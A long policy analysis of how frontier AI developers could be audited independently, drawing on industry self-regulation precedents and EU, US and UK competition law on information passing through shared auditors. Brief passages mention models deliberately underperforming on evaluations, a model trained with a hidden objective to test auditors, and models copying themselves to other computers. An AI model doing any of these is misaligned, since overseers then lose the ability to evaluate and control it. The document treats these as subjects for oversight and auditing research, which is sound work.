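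The new board seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments would not let it inspect audit firms in their countries, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that auditors still paid by their clients do better work when someone outside the profession can check it, though the study was not a randomised trial.

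### Hospitals and stockbrokers

American hospitals need approval to treat patients under Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. Most get it through a private accreditor, the Joint Commission, which hospital and medical associations founded. Medicare sends state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals soon after the accreditor's visit. These inspections are much like Gujarat's back-checks.

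In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 500 of these repeat inspections. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed the problem at 123 of them. Medicare could do little because Congress had written the accreditor's special status into law. Congress removed that status in 2008.

Although the accreditor missed many deficiencies, its hospitals did not have higher death rates. A 2018 study in the *BMJ* compared Medicare patients with common medical conditions and found that 10.2% of those treated at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at hospitals that relied on state inspectors. Either the missed deficiencies mattered less than they seemed, or better hospitals choose accreditation.

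The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many popular stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which cost investors money. The association could fine or expel dealers, but it had not dealt with the problem.

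The SEC, which supervised the association, concluded in an August 1996 report that dealers had too much influence over the association and that enforcement had been weak. The association put its regulatory work in a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry more seats on its boards, and promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

People who want a similar body for AI tend to stress the role of its supervisor, which the Cato Institute (2026) describes as a public backstop. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* also favours such a body, but accepts that industry capture is a real risk. The Nasdaq case supports both points. The SEC had enough power to force a fix, but two professors using public price data found the problem first.

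### Why some bodies do better

The five industries gave their bodies very different powers:

| Body | What a failing member risked | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | Embarrassment before other chief executives and higher insurance premiums | Licensed and inspected the plants itself |
| Responsible Care, before certification | Expulsion, in theory | Regulated pollution but did not supervise the programme |
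| Accountants' peer review | Follow-up reviews and, in theory, expulsion | Oversaw the system but left most of the work to the profession |
| Hospital accreditation | Losing the easiest route into Medicare | Rechecked a sample but could not replace the accreditor |
| Securities dealers' association | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Supervised the association and eventually forced it to change |

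The formal powers of the five bodies do not explain their results very well. The securities dealers' association had the strongest penalties and a government supervisor, but INPO, which could not fine anyone, has the best reputation of the five.

The members' own interests may explain more. Industry bodies seem to be better at preventing harm that hurts their members than harm that their members profit from. Nuclear operators had good reason to fear an accident at another operator's plant, while stockbrokers had much less reason to stop a practice that made money for many of them at their customers' expense.

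Having someone else repeat part of the audit also helps. Checks by Gujarat's colleges and the accounting oversight board seem to have improved the auditing, while those by Medicare's state inspectors mostly exposed a problem that Medicare lacked the power to fix. Bad results need consequences too, whether from a regulator, an insurer or a customer.

There are only a few of these famous cases, and people often study an industry body because it has failed. These cases can suggest what to try, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat.

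### Would the lessons carry over to AI?

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers have an interest in preventing a spectacular accident at a rival. They would have much less interest in policing something that benefits them all, such as a weak standard that lets everyone release models sooner.

The small number of AI developers would help in one way, because chief executives could hardly ignore a ranking of only six companies. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas American power companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and could help one another without losing business. A developer at the bottom of the ranking might also leave, while INPO's members knew that the NRC would still regulate them if they left.

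The speed of AI development is a more practical problem. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside assessors rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. They also described developers updating models mid-test, which invalidated the earlier results. A second team back-checking an AI audit would need access to exactly the same version of the model, so developers would have to keep a copy.

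The difference between factory audits and AI audits that is hardest to overcome is that AI has no equivalent of a pollution limit. Gujarat's regulator allowed 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, and two competent people with the right equipment could agree on whether a factory exceeded it. Assessors of AI models do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. If a second team repeats a test and gets the same score, that shows the first team was honest and careful, but the test may still be a poor guide to whether the model is safe.

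Back-checks would still catch the kind of cheating Gujarat's auditors did, such as reporting tests they never ran. They would work best on specific claims, like the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks, and would help less with judging whether managers take safety seriously.

An industry body could also test its auditors with faults it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. That would be awkward in a chemical plant but fairly easy with an AI model, because a developer can copy the model and train a hidden flaw into the copy. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and three of four teams of investigators found it. Regular tests like this would let accreditors measure an auditor's skill directly, but not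 its honesty with a paying client.

### Who should pay AI auditors?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay its auditor, as the White House Accord allows. It is quick to set up, and the companies can pay for serious work. But it gives auditors much the same incentives as Gujarat's old system did. Reputation may protect AI auditors better, since a few well-known research groups have more to lose than an obscure firm that sells cheap reports. But they also have fewer clients to choose from. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business to lose.

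The main alternative is a common fund, such as the "AI Assessment Fund" in a proposal that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025. Developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

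The proposal adopts two of Gujarat's four measures, a central fund and an outsider who picks the auditor, but not back-checks or pay for accuracy. Adding back-checks would be worth the money, since assessors who can't be fired by a developer could still be careless or eager to please a future employer. The funding formula also needs revising, because a developer that rents its computing power has less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres, so it could contribute much less for equally dangerous models.

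Because the fund is voluntary, a developer that disliked its audit could stop paying into it. Brundage and colleagues mention two stronger versions, a levy on the whole industry and a pool run by a regulator. But a government that ran the pool might favour some companies, so the people who collect the money should not also choose the auditors.

Insurers, rather than the audited companies, could pay for audits. The idea has a long history in Germany. After a steam boiler explosion killed a worker at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

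Insurers have less reason to insist on accurate audits for the worst AI risks. An insurer that covers losses up to $1 billion has no extra financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster. Premiums were also easier to set for boiler explosions, which were frequent and local, whereas a failure in a popular AI model could affect customers everywhere at once. Tech Policy Press suggests that getting the incentives right would require clear liability laws. Insurers may be most useful for ordinary failures, such as a faulty AI agent that deletes a customer's files.

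Large customers could also pay for audits, as brands did for factory audits. Short and colleagues' results suggest that auditors would then report somewhat more problems. But a bank that paid for an audit of a popular model would also help competitors that paid nothing, so most customers would probably wait for someone else to pay.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these models because they think there is too little evidence, which is a fair description of the research on AI. But the Gujarat experiment is good evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors when nobody checks the results, and a body that wanted to start quickly could copy most of its system. It could collect a fixed contribution from each developer, assign auditors at random, and pay them enough to do the job properly. A government institute could then repeat a fifth of the tests without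 telling the auditors in advance which ones.

Assigning auditors at random would leave less to chance with AI developers than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of firms audited hundreds of factories. Only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and conflicts of interest would rule some of them out for particular developers. If the body also rotated its auditors every few years, each would soon have worked inside most of the leading companies.

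## What does an AI auditor see, and how could it reach a rival?

An auditor who has worked inside several developers knows a great deal that each would like to keep from the others. How much the auditor knows depends mainly on how thorough the audits were.

### What a serious audit needs

To test a developer's claim that its newest model will not help customers make biological weapons, an auditor needs access to the model, including a version without its filters. That version shows how much harm the model could do if the filters failed. The auditor may also need the model's internals, such as the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), to investigate whether it is deliberately doing badly on the test. Training records could show whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

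The newest model may not be the riskiest, so the auditor also needs to know which other versions the developer keeps. Records of how the company allocates its computing power can reveal a large undisclosed training run, and incident logs show whether the filters have failed before. The auditor also has to examine the company's security, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without filters. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

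Auditors read governance documents, such as release checklists and records of decisions, to learn who could have stopped a release. They also interview staff to find out whether people follow the written procedures.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors would see everything available at the lower ones and more of this material. The cost estimates are very rough.

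| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, tested from outside with filters on or off, and a little internal information about it |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems, samples of training data and logs, computing records, past incidents, governance records, and staff in several departments |
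| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, all training data, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety and security |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware itself, and company sites at short notice |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but exposing a large hidden training run would probably take an AAL-3 audit.

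An auditor's knowledge becomes much more valuable to a competitor between AAL-2 and AAL-3, the largest increase between any two levels. An AAL-2 auditor mainly learns what a developer has done, whereas an AAL-3 auditor reviews major training and deployment decisions as the company makes them, and so knows what it will do next. An industry body that audited six developers at AAL-3 would be able to forecast the AI market better than any of its members. AAL-4 would give more people this knowledge because it requires several separate audit teams with full access.

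### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded outside evaluators with employee-like access, as Anthropic has since begun to do. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. They would have desks, entry badges and company computers, and could approach staff directly, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would also do this, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

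Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, while an embedded evaluator has only a contract with the company and may want one with its competitor next.

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions.

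Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations defined beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

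Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Even METR has less access than an auditor would at AAL-3, who could also examine the architecture.

OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors are narrower still. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they do not fulfil Altman's promise, because they are short pilots that give assessors no access to the company's internal chat and limit whom assessors can talk to. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

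METR is one of the four, so the same non-profit now assesses two direct competitors from the inside. What METR's staff learn at OpenAI could plausibly help them spot problems at Anthropic, but each company has reason to wonder how much of its information they will remember when they assess the other.

### Which information would a rival want?

Much of what an auditor learns has little commercial use. A Mondaq article on competition law lists model weaknesses, signs of an attack, malicious uses and incident reports among the safer subjects for developers to discuss. If a developer learns that criminals are hiding dangerous requests inside long documents, it can fix its filters, but the warning doesn't help it set prices. Sharing such facts rarely harms competition, even if it embarrasses the company that had the problem.

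Release dates, training plans, costs, customers and the abilities of unreleased models are competitively sensitive. A leak of this information harms the company it belongs to and may also harm customers. For example, a developer that knows its main rival will release nothing before spring has less reason to cut its prices this winter.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and model architectures are typical examples. A training method may stay valuable to a rival for years, unlike a release date, which is worthless once the model is out. If a rival obtained the method, customers might benefit for a while from its better product, but developers would have less reason to spend money on research and even less reason to admit auditors.

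Some material is dangerous whoever has it, including working instructions for getting past a model's filters, detailed steps for making a pathogen, and the weights of a powerful model without safeguards. An auditor must protect this material from everyone, including people outside the AI industry.

One piece of information can belong to several of these classes. Suppose an unreleased model scores 80% on a test of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, while the developer's current model scores 45%. Other developers and the government have a good safety reason to know that models are approaching a dangerous threshold. But rivals would also learn from the score that a new model exists and that it is probably much better at biology. If the auditor also reports how much computing power the training took, a rival can estimate how efficient the developer's secret methods are. If the auditor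 includes the model's answers, the report might help somebody make the weapon.

Developers and evaluators have already had to deal with this overlap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and concluded that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

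That is a reasonable argument, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress, and outsiders can't check whether it is true in a particular case. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions. Two cases do not prove much, but they fit the expectation that auditors who see more have to leave out more of their evidence when they publish.

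### How the information could travel

The audit report is the most obvious way for information to reach a rival. It is also fairly easy to control, because the developer can read a draft and ask for deletions. But a deletion can itself reveal information. If the table of contents lists a chapter on "the second model" and the chapter is blank, readers learn that a second model exists. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without giving away the redacted information.

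Benchmarking a developer against its peers can reveal a rival's information even when it names no one. Many companies want to know how they compare with others, and an auditor might tell a developer that it uses 4% of its computing power for safety while its peers use 10%. If the auditor has only one other client in the industry, the 10% is that client's figure.

An auditor's advice can reveal one client's methods to another. An auditor who has seen a clever filter at one developer will naturally think of it when a second developer's filter fails, and might recommend "a separate model trained on failed attacks" without remembering where the idea came from. Forbidding all such advice would stop good safety practices from spreading, but the same method may also make the rival's model cheaper to run or more attractive to customers.

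People also change clients and employers, and they keep what they have learned. Someone who has spent months inside a developer may recognise a promising line of research at their next job, or advise against one that they have seen fail. Knowing what failed can be extremely valuable to a rival, and it would be hard to prove that the knowledge came from an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI raised this danger with evaluators, according to Reuters, which describes the concern but not an actual leak. One measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, but it would not restrict which jobs they take afterwards.

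An industry body's members sit on its committees, which gives information a route to rivals that an ordinary audit firm does not have. If the auditors ask the technical committee to approve a new test for models that copy themselves to other computers, a committee member from a rival company may ask why the test has become urgent. Even a vague answer suggests that some developer's model has begun copying itself. The budget committee could infer something similar from a request for four extra biologists in March.

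Just knowing that an audit is happening can tell a competitor something. If developers normally call in auditors a month before a release, anyone who learns that an audit has begun can guess the release date. Competitors may also infer that a developer has changed its system when a certificate expires early, or that a launch will be late when an expected certificate doesn't appear. These signals are hard to suppress, because an audit that nobody hears about does little to reassure the public.

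Finally, outsiders can steal information from the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it will be a more attractive target now that it works inside two leading developers.

An auditor could also leak information through its own tools. Auditors use AI to read long documents, and the best models for this come from the companies they audit. If an auditor pasted OpenAI's training records into a commercial version of Claude, it would send those records to Anthropic's computers.

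### An auditor that could stop several developers

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme that would deliberately share some information with rivals. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn about the discovery and pause related work. They all resume only after somebody has analysed the danger, suitable precautions are in place and the developers have met certain safety thresholds.

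The paper describes several versions of a coordinated pause, from voluntary pauses to a legal requirement. In the "mutual auditor" version, one auditor evaluates several developers' models, and the developers have agreed to all pause if any model fails.

Suppose developers A, B and C join such a scheme and C's model fails a test of hacking skills. The auditor can send A and B a notice to stop, so they do not need to see C's results or take C's word. This is an advantage over a scheme in which competitors inspect one another. But A and B still learn that somebody has built a model with unusual hacking skills. Each knows its own model passed, so A can narrow the source down to B or C. If the scheme had only two members, the notice would identify the other one. The auditor must also specify which work to pause, and this shows roughly what the dangerous model can do.

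The scheme would also change the auditor's incentives. When a developer fails an ordinary audit, its competitors may be pleased. Under a mutual auditor, one failure would stop work at every client, so they would all have a reason to hope the auditor finds nothing. An auditor that halted three companies over a faulty test might lose all of them as clients. But each developer would also have a strong interest in helping the others build safe models, which might prevent some failures.

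Amodei's plan contains similar elements. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that companies can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. Amodei's next step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires coordination. The firm suggests that companies could coordinate through checkpoints, so that a model with a certain level of hacking ability would need to pass particular safety tests before its developer continued work on it.

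If one organisation checked these limits at every company, it would be close to a mutual auditor. But a checkpoint stops only the developer that reaches it, while Alaga and Schuett's scheme stops the others too. A joint pause is therefore more likely to look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which competition law treats very seriously.

### A recommendation that gives away a release date

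Information can also leak in simpler ways. Suppose developers A and B use the same audit firm, which has one team of biologists. A tells the firm in confidence that it will release a new model on 22 March. The biologists need six weeks to test a new model, so the firm reserves them for A from 8 February.

Meanwhile, the firm is finishing a routine audit of B and has found a fault in B's filter for biological weapons requests. It recommends that B repair the filter by 29 January, so that the biologists can retest it the following week. It adds that the biologists will not be free again until the week of 22 March.

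The recommendation is only about B. It does not name A or mention a release, so a colleague checking the report for confidential information might well approve it.

But B knows that before its last release, the same biologists spent six weeks testing its model and finished the day before the launch. A has publicly named the firm as its auditor, so a six-week gap ending on 22 March suggests that A will release a model around then. B can't be certain, because the biologists might be working for a third client, but it can compare the date with industry rumours and A's other activities. Even a weak clue could help B choose between two dates it already suspected.

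B had planned to release its own model in April. It might now aim for early March and cut its safety tests short to release before A. Or it might postpone a price cut planned for February, because it no longer expects a new model from A to take its customers before late March. Those customers would pay more for several weeks without knowing that an audit was the reason.

The firm gave B a sensible deadline and explained it honestly. It could have left out when the biologists would next be free, but B would probably have asked what would happen if the repair took longer.

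## When does competition law treat an auditor as a link between competitors?

Competition law treats the audit firm's honest recommendation very differently from a secret agreement between A and B to compete less aggressively, even though the recommendation could harm B's customers just as much. The difference depends mainly on what A, B and the firm each knew and intended.

An auditor can lawfully work for several competitors, as accountants and lawyers do every day. But if the competitors coordinate through the auditor instead of deciding independently, they can be liable even if they have never spoken to one another, and so can the auditor.

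### Why sharing information can be illegal

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate, without reaching an agreement, instead of facing the risks of competition.

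Companies can break either law without agreeing on a price. If two developers know each other's plans, both can compete less hard without promising anything. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) adds that members of a cartel can use such information to catch anyone who breaks the cartel's agreement. The paper's list of sensitive information covers much of what a thorough AI audit would reveal.

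American law requires an agreement, but an agreement to exchange information can be enough. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts typically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", meaning regardless of their effects. Courts judge most other agreements, normally including bare exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

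EU law makes a similar distinction. A restriction "by object" is so likely to harm competition that the authorities need not prove its effects, as they must for other restrictions. In theory, a company can defend even a restriction by object under Article 101(3), which exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm. Hua and Belfield think this would be very difficult in practice.

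EU law is stricter than American law about sharing future plans. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, competitors can infringe the law "by object" simply by discussing subjects such as commercial strategy and future product characteristics, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023). A developer that told a rival what its next model could do might therefore break EU law even if nobody could show that customers had suffered. An American court would probably want evidence of the effects.

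### What American courts consider

The US Supreme Court came close to banning exchanges of prices outright in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern states would tell a competitor, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, expecting the same in return. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, but the Court held the practice illegal because it tended to keep prices stable. The companies shipped about 90% of the region's boxes and sold similar products. Lower prices would not have led customers to buy many more boxes, so a company that cut its prices would have gained sales mainly from its competitors.

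In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Court said that exchanging prices is not automatically illegal, because exchanges of information can sometimes make a market more competitive. It directed judges to look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and warned that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to do harm.

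*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is closer to the situation of a shared auditor because an outside consultant handled the data. Exxon and 13 other oil companies supplied detailed information about what they paid managers and technical staff, and the consultant compiled it and distributed the results. A former Exxon employee claimed that the companies used the results to hold down salaries. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law, but its opinion is a useful guide to what judges consider.

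An exchange of information is more suspect if a few companies dominate the market and sell similar things. It is also more suspect if the information is current or about the future, if it reveals what particular companies are doing, and if the public cannot see it. Regular meetings to discuss the information also increase suspicion. In *Todd*, the companies could see the salary data but their employees could not, so the employees could not use it to bargain for higher pay.

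Most of these points would count against frontier AI developers. There are only a few leading developers, and an auditor's most valuable knowledge concerns their unpublished plans. But AI models differ more than cardboard boxes do and improve quickly, which would make coordination harder to sustain. The type of information also matters a great deal. An auditor that published an account of last year's filter failures would face little legal risk under any of these tests.

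Competitors have no guaranteed antitrust safety zone for sharing sensitive information, even when they hire a third party to manage the exchange, the lawyer Cernak warns in *Best antitrust practices for exchanging competitive information via third parties*. Cernak thinks such exchanges have become riskier because machine learning can help a company predict what a specific competitor will do next.

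### Hubs, spokes and rims

When competitors coordinate through an outsider, lawyers call the outsider the hub and the competitors the spokes. The hub has a separate relationship with each spoke, such as a supply contract or an audit contract. Lawyers call these relationships "vertical" because the two sides do not compete with each other. Most vertical contracts are harmless, and American courts usually judge them under the rule of reason.

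To show that the competitors acted together, a regulator or plaintiff has to prove that they had an understanding with one another, known as the "rim" of the wheel. A court can treat the whole arrangement as an agreement between competitors, rather than a set of separate contracts, only if there is a rim. It may then condemn the agreement automatically if it concerns prices or output.

Competitors rarely put such an understanding in writing, so courts infer it from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors. The letter asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films the chains had already shown, and to stop those cinemas from showing the films in double bills. It named all eight distributors as recipients, so each knew the others had received the same request.

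The distributors largely went along with it. A distributor that imposed these terms alone would have risked losing business to the others, and the terms were a sharp change from past practice. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, although nobody produced evidence that they had discussed the plan with one another. The Court held it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

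The evidence was stronger in *Toys "R" Us v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000). The toy retailer was losing sales to warehouse clubs such as Costco, which charged less. It persuaded major toymakers, including Mattel and Hasbro, not to sell the clubs the same toys it stocked. Some toymakers were willing to give up this growing source of sales only if their competitors did the same, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them that they would. A federal appeals court upheld the Commission's finding that the toymakers had made an agreement among themselves, with the retailer as organiser.

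Six developers that independently hired the same auditor would have six vertical contracts but no agreement with one another (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy). It would make little difference if they chose the auditor because their competitors had, since companies often prefer a well-known firm. A court would be suspicious if a developer accepted something that made commercial sense only if the others accepted it too, such as a promise not to release a model until all six had finished their audits.

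### The British test

British courts have a more precise test for information passed through an intermediary. It comes from a 2006 Court of Appeal judgment on two cases, one about replica football shirts and one about toys.

The retailer JJB Sports gave the shirt maker Umbro information about its prices, and Umbro used this to persuade a discount retailer to raise its own. In the toy case, Hasbro assured the retailers Argos and Littlewoods that each would sell at its recommended prices. The court held that A, B and C are all parties to a concerted practice if:

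1. A tells B its future pricing intentions, and a court can infer that A intends B to influence the market by passing them to A's competitors;
2. B passes them to a competitor, C, and a court can infer that C knows the circumstances in which A disclosed them; and
3. C uses the information in deciding its own future prices.

The court also doubted that A should be liable if it never actually foresaw that B would use the information in this way. A developer could therefore give an auditor its release date without much risk under British law, as long as it honestly expected the auditor to keep the date secret.

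The test refers to prices, and it is uncertain how easily a court would extend it to release dates or safety test results. A court could do so by analogy, since a release date can be as useful to a rival as a price.

### The consultants from Zurich

The intermediaries in the British cases were suppliers, which had their own reasons to care about shop prices. An auditor sells nothing in the AI market, but EU competition law can still apply to it. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, argued in the EU that the law did not cover a firm that sold nothing in the market concerned, and lost.

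AC-Treuhand managed professional associations, compiled market statistics and audited the figures that companies reported, sometimes at their premises. Its clients included producers of heat stabilisers (chemicals used in plastics) who were fixing prices and sharing out customers. AC-Treuhand organised meetings, supplied the producers with sales data and offered to mediate when they quarrelled. The European Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 each on AC-Treuhand for conduct between 1993 and 2000.

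In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fines. It found nothing in Article 101 that limits the prohibition to companies active in the affected market, and thought such a limit would let those who help cartels escape liability. A participant is liable if it intends to contribute to the common aims and either knows what the others are doing or could reasonably foresee it and accepts the risk. The Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, had recommended the opposite result.

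The judgment does not make ordinary auditing legally risky. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that AC-Treuhand knew all the facts and that its services were meant to help the producers achieve anti-competitive aims. An auditor that checked a developer's computing records without knowing about a cartel would be in a very different position. But if it realised its clients were using those records to enforce production quotas and carried on, its status as an auditor would not protect it from liability.

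### Silence after a message

An industry body can also send information directly to its members. A Lithuanian case about E-TURAS, a travel booking system, mainly concerned the recipients' responsibility for what they do after receiving such information.

At 12:20 pm on 27 August 2009, the administrator of an online travel booking system owned by Eturas told travel agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3% from 2 pm that day. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an illegal practice. Some agencies said they had never read the message.

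In *Case C-74/14, Eturas* (EU Law Radar), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume an agency had taken part if the agency knew about the message and did nothing. A court could not presume that an agency knew about the message merely because the administrator had sent it, but could rely on other consistent evidence. The agency could then defend itself by showing that it had not received the message or looked at it.

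An agency that knew about the cap could also escape liability by reporting the practice to the authorities, objecting publicly, or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts. The EU Law Radar text shows that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough, because the agencies could not tell who else had received the message.

An AI body could create a similar problem with a badly worded circular, for example by telling members that it would delay everyone's certificates until May "to avoid a disorderly series of launches". A developer that read this and said nothing would risk liability in the EU. It should object in writing and keep making its own release decisions. Claiming to have ignored the message would be a poor defence if the developer also delayed its model until May.

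### When is a client responsible?

In a third EU case, *VM Remonts* (2016), a company's confidential bid reached its competitors without its knowledge. The Latvian company had outside help with a tender to supply food to schools. A subcontractor on that work also prepared bids for two competitors, and used the first company's draft to set one about 5% lower and the other a further 5% below that, according to Noerr's *European Court of Justice rules on liability for independent service providers* (2016).

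A company is automatically liable in the EU for what its employees do, even if they disobey instructions. The Court was more lenient about independent contractors. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*, it held that a company is responsible for a contractor's part in a concerted practice only if at least one of these is true:

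- The contractor was really acting under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew about the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to help.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen what they would do and was prepared to accept the risk.

This difference is another reason to prefer independent auditors to peer review. If developer A lent an engineer to review B, and the engineer told B about A's next model, A could be liable for its employee's disclosure. If an independent auditor told B the same thing, A would have a good defence as long as it had no reason to expect the leak.

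A careless developer could still meet the last of the three conditions. Wolters Kluwer thinks "reasonably foreseen" might be a low threshold, and suggests that companies put confidentiality clauses in contractors' agreements or stop contractors from working for several competitors at once. Confidentiality clauses are easy to add, but exclusivity would be much harder for AI developers because few auditors can assess frontier models. It would also make a shared industry body impossible.

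The *VM Remonts* rule may be stricter than the British one, which puts more weight on what the company actually foresaw. It is not entirely clear how British courts would now reconcile the two rules, since they generally follow EU competition judgments from before Brexit but may sometimes depart from them.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept that competitors can exchange information indirectly. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines* lists the possible channels as a trade association, a supplier, a customer, a third-party service provider or a shared algorithm. An audit firm would count as a service provider. The guidelines also presume that a company that receives sensitive information takes it into account, although the company can try to prove otherwise. A developer that unexpectedly receives a rival's plans is therefore safer rejecting them promptly than keeping them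 and saying nothing.

### Are shared AI auditors a special case?

No court or competition authority appears to have decided whether an AI safety auditor acted as a hub linking competitors, so lawyers have to reason from cases in other markets, such as those for boxes, toys and holidays. The most detailed analyses are by Hua and Belfield, on EU law, and Felstead, on American law. They agree that using an independent third party is usually safer than direct contact between developers, but they consider different arrangements.

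Hua and Belfield start with developers that inspect one another. An inspector from a rival company would see unpublished research. Information is usually made less sensitive by waiting until it is old or by combining it with other companies' data, but neither would help much because an inspection needs recent information about one company. EU authorities generally regard information more than a year old as historic, but Hua and Belfield think it would lose its value faster in AI.

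They also doubt that developers could justify such inspections under Article 101(3). That exemption covers only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefits, and a research institute could probably do the same checks without giving a competitor access. They especially recommend using an outsider to check computing power, which is a large part of a developer's costs. If only competitors had the skills, the companies would need contracts that strictly limited how the inspectors used what they learned.

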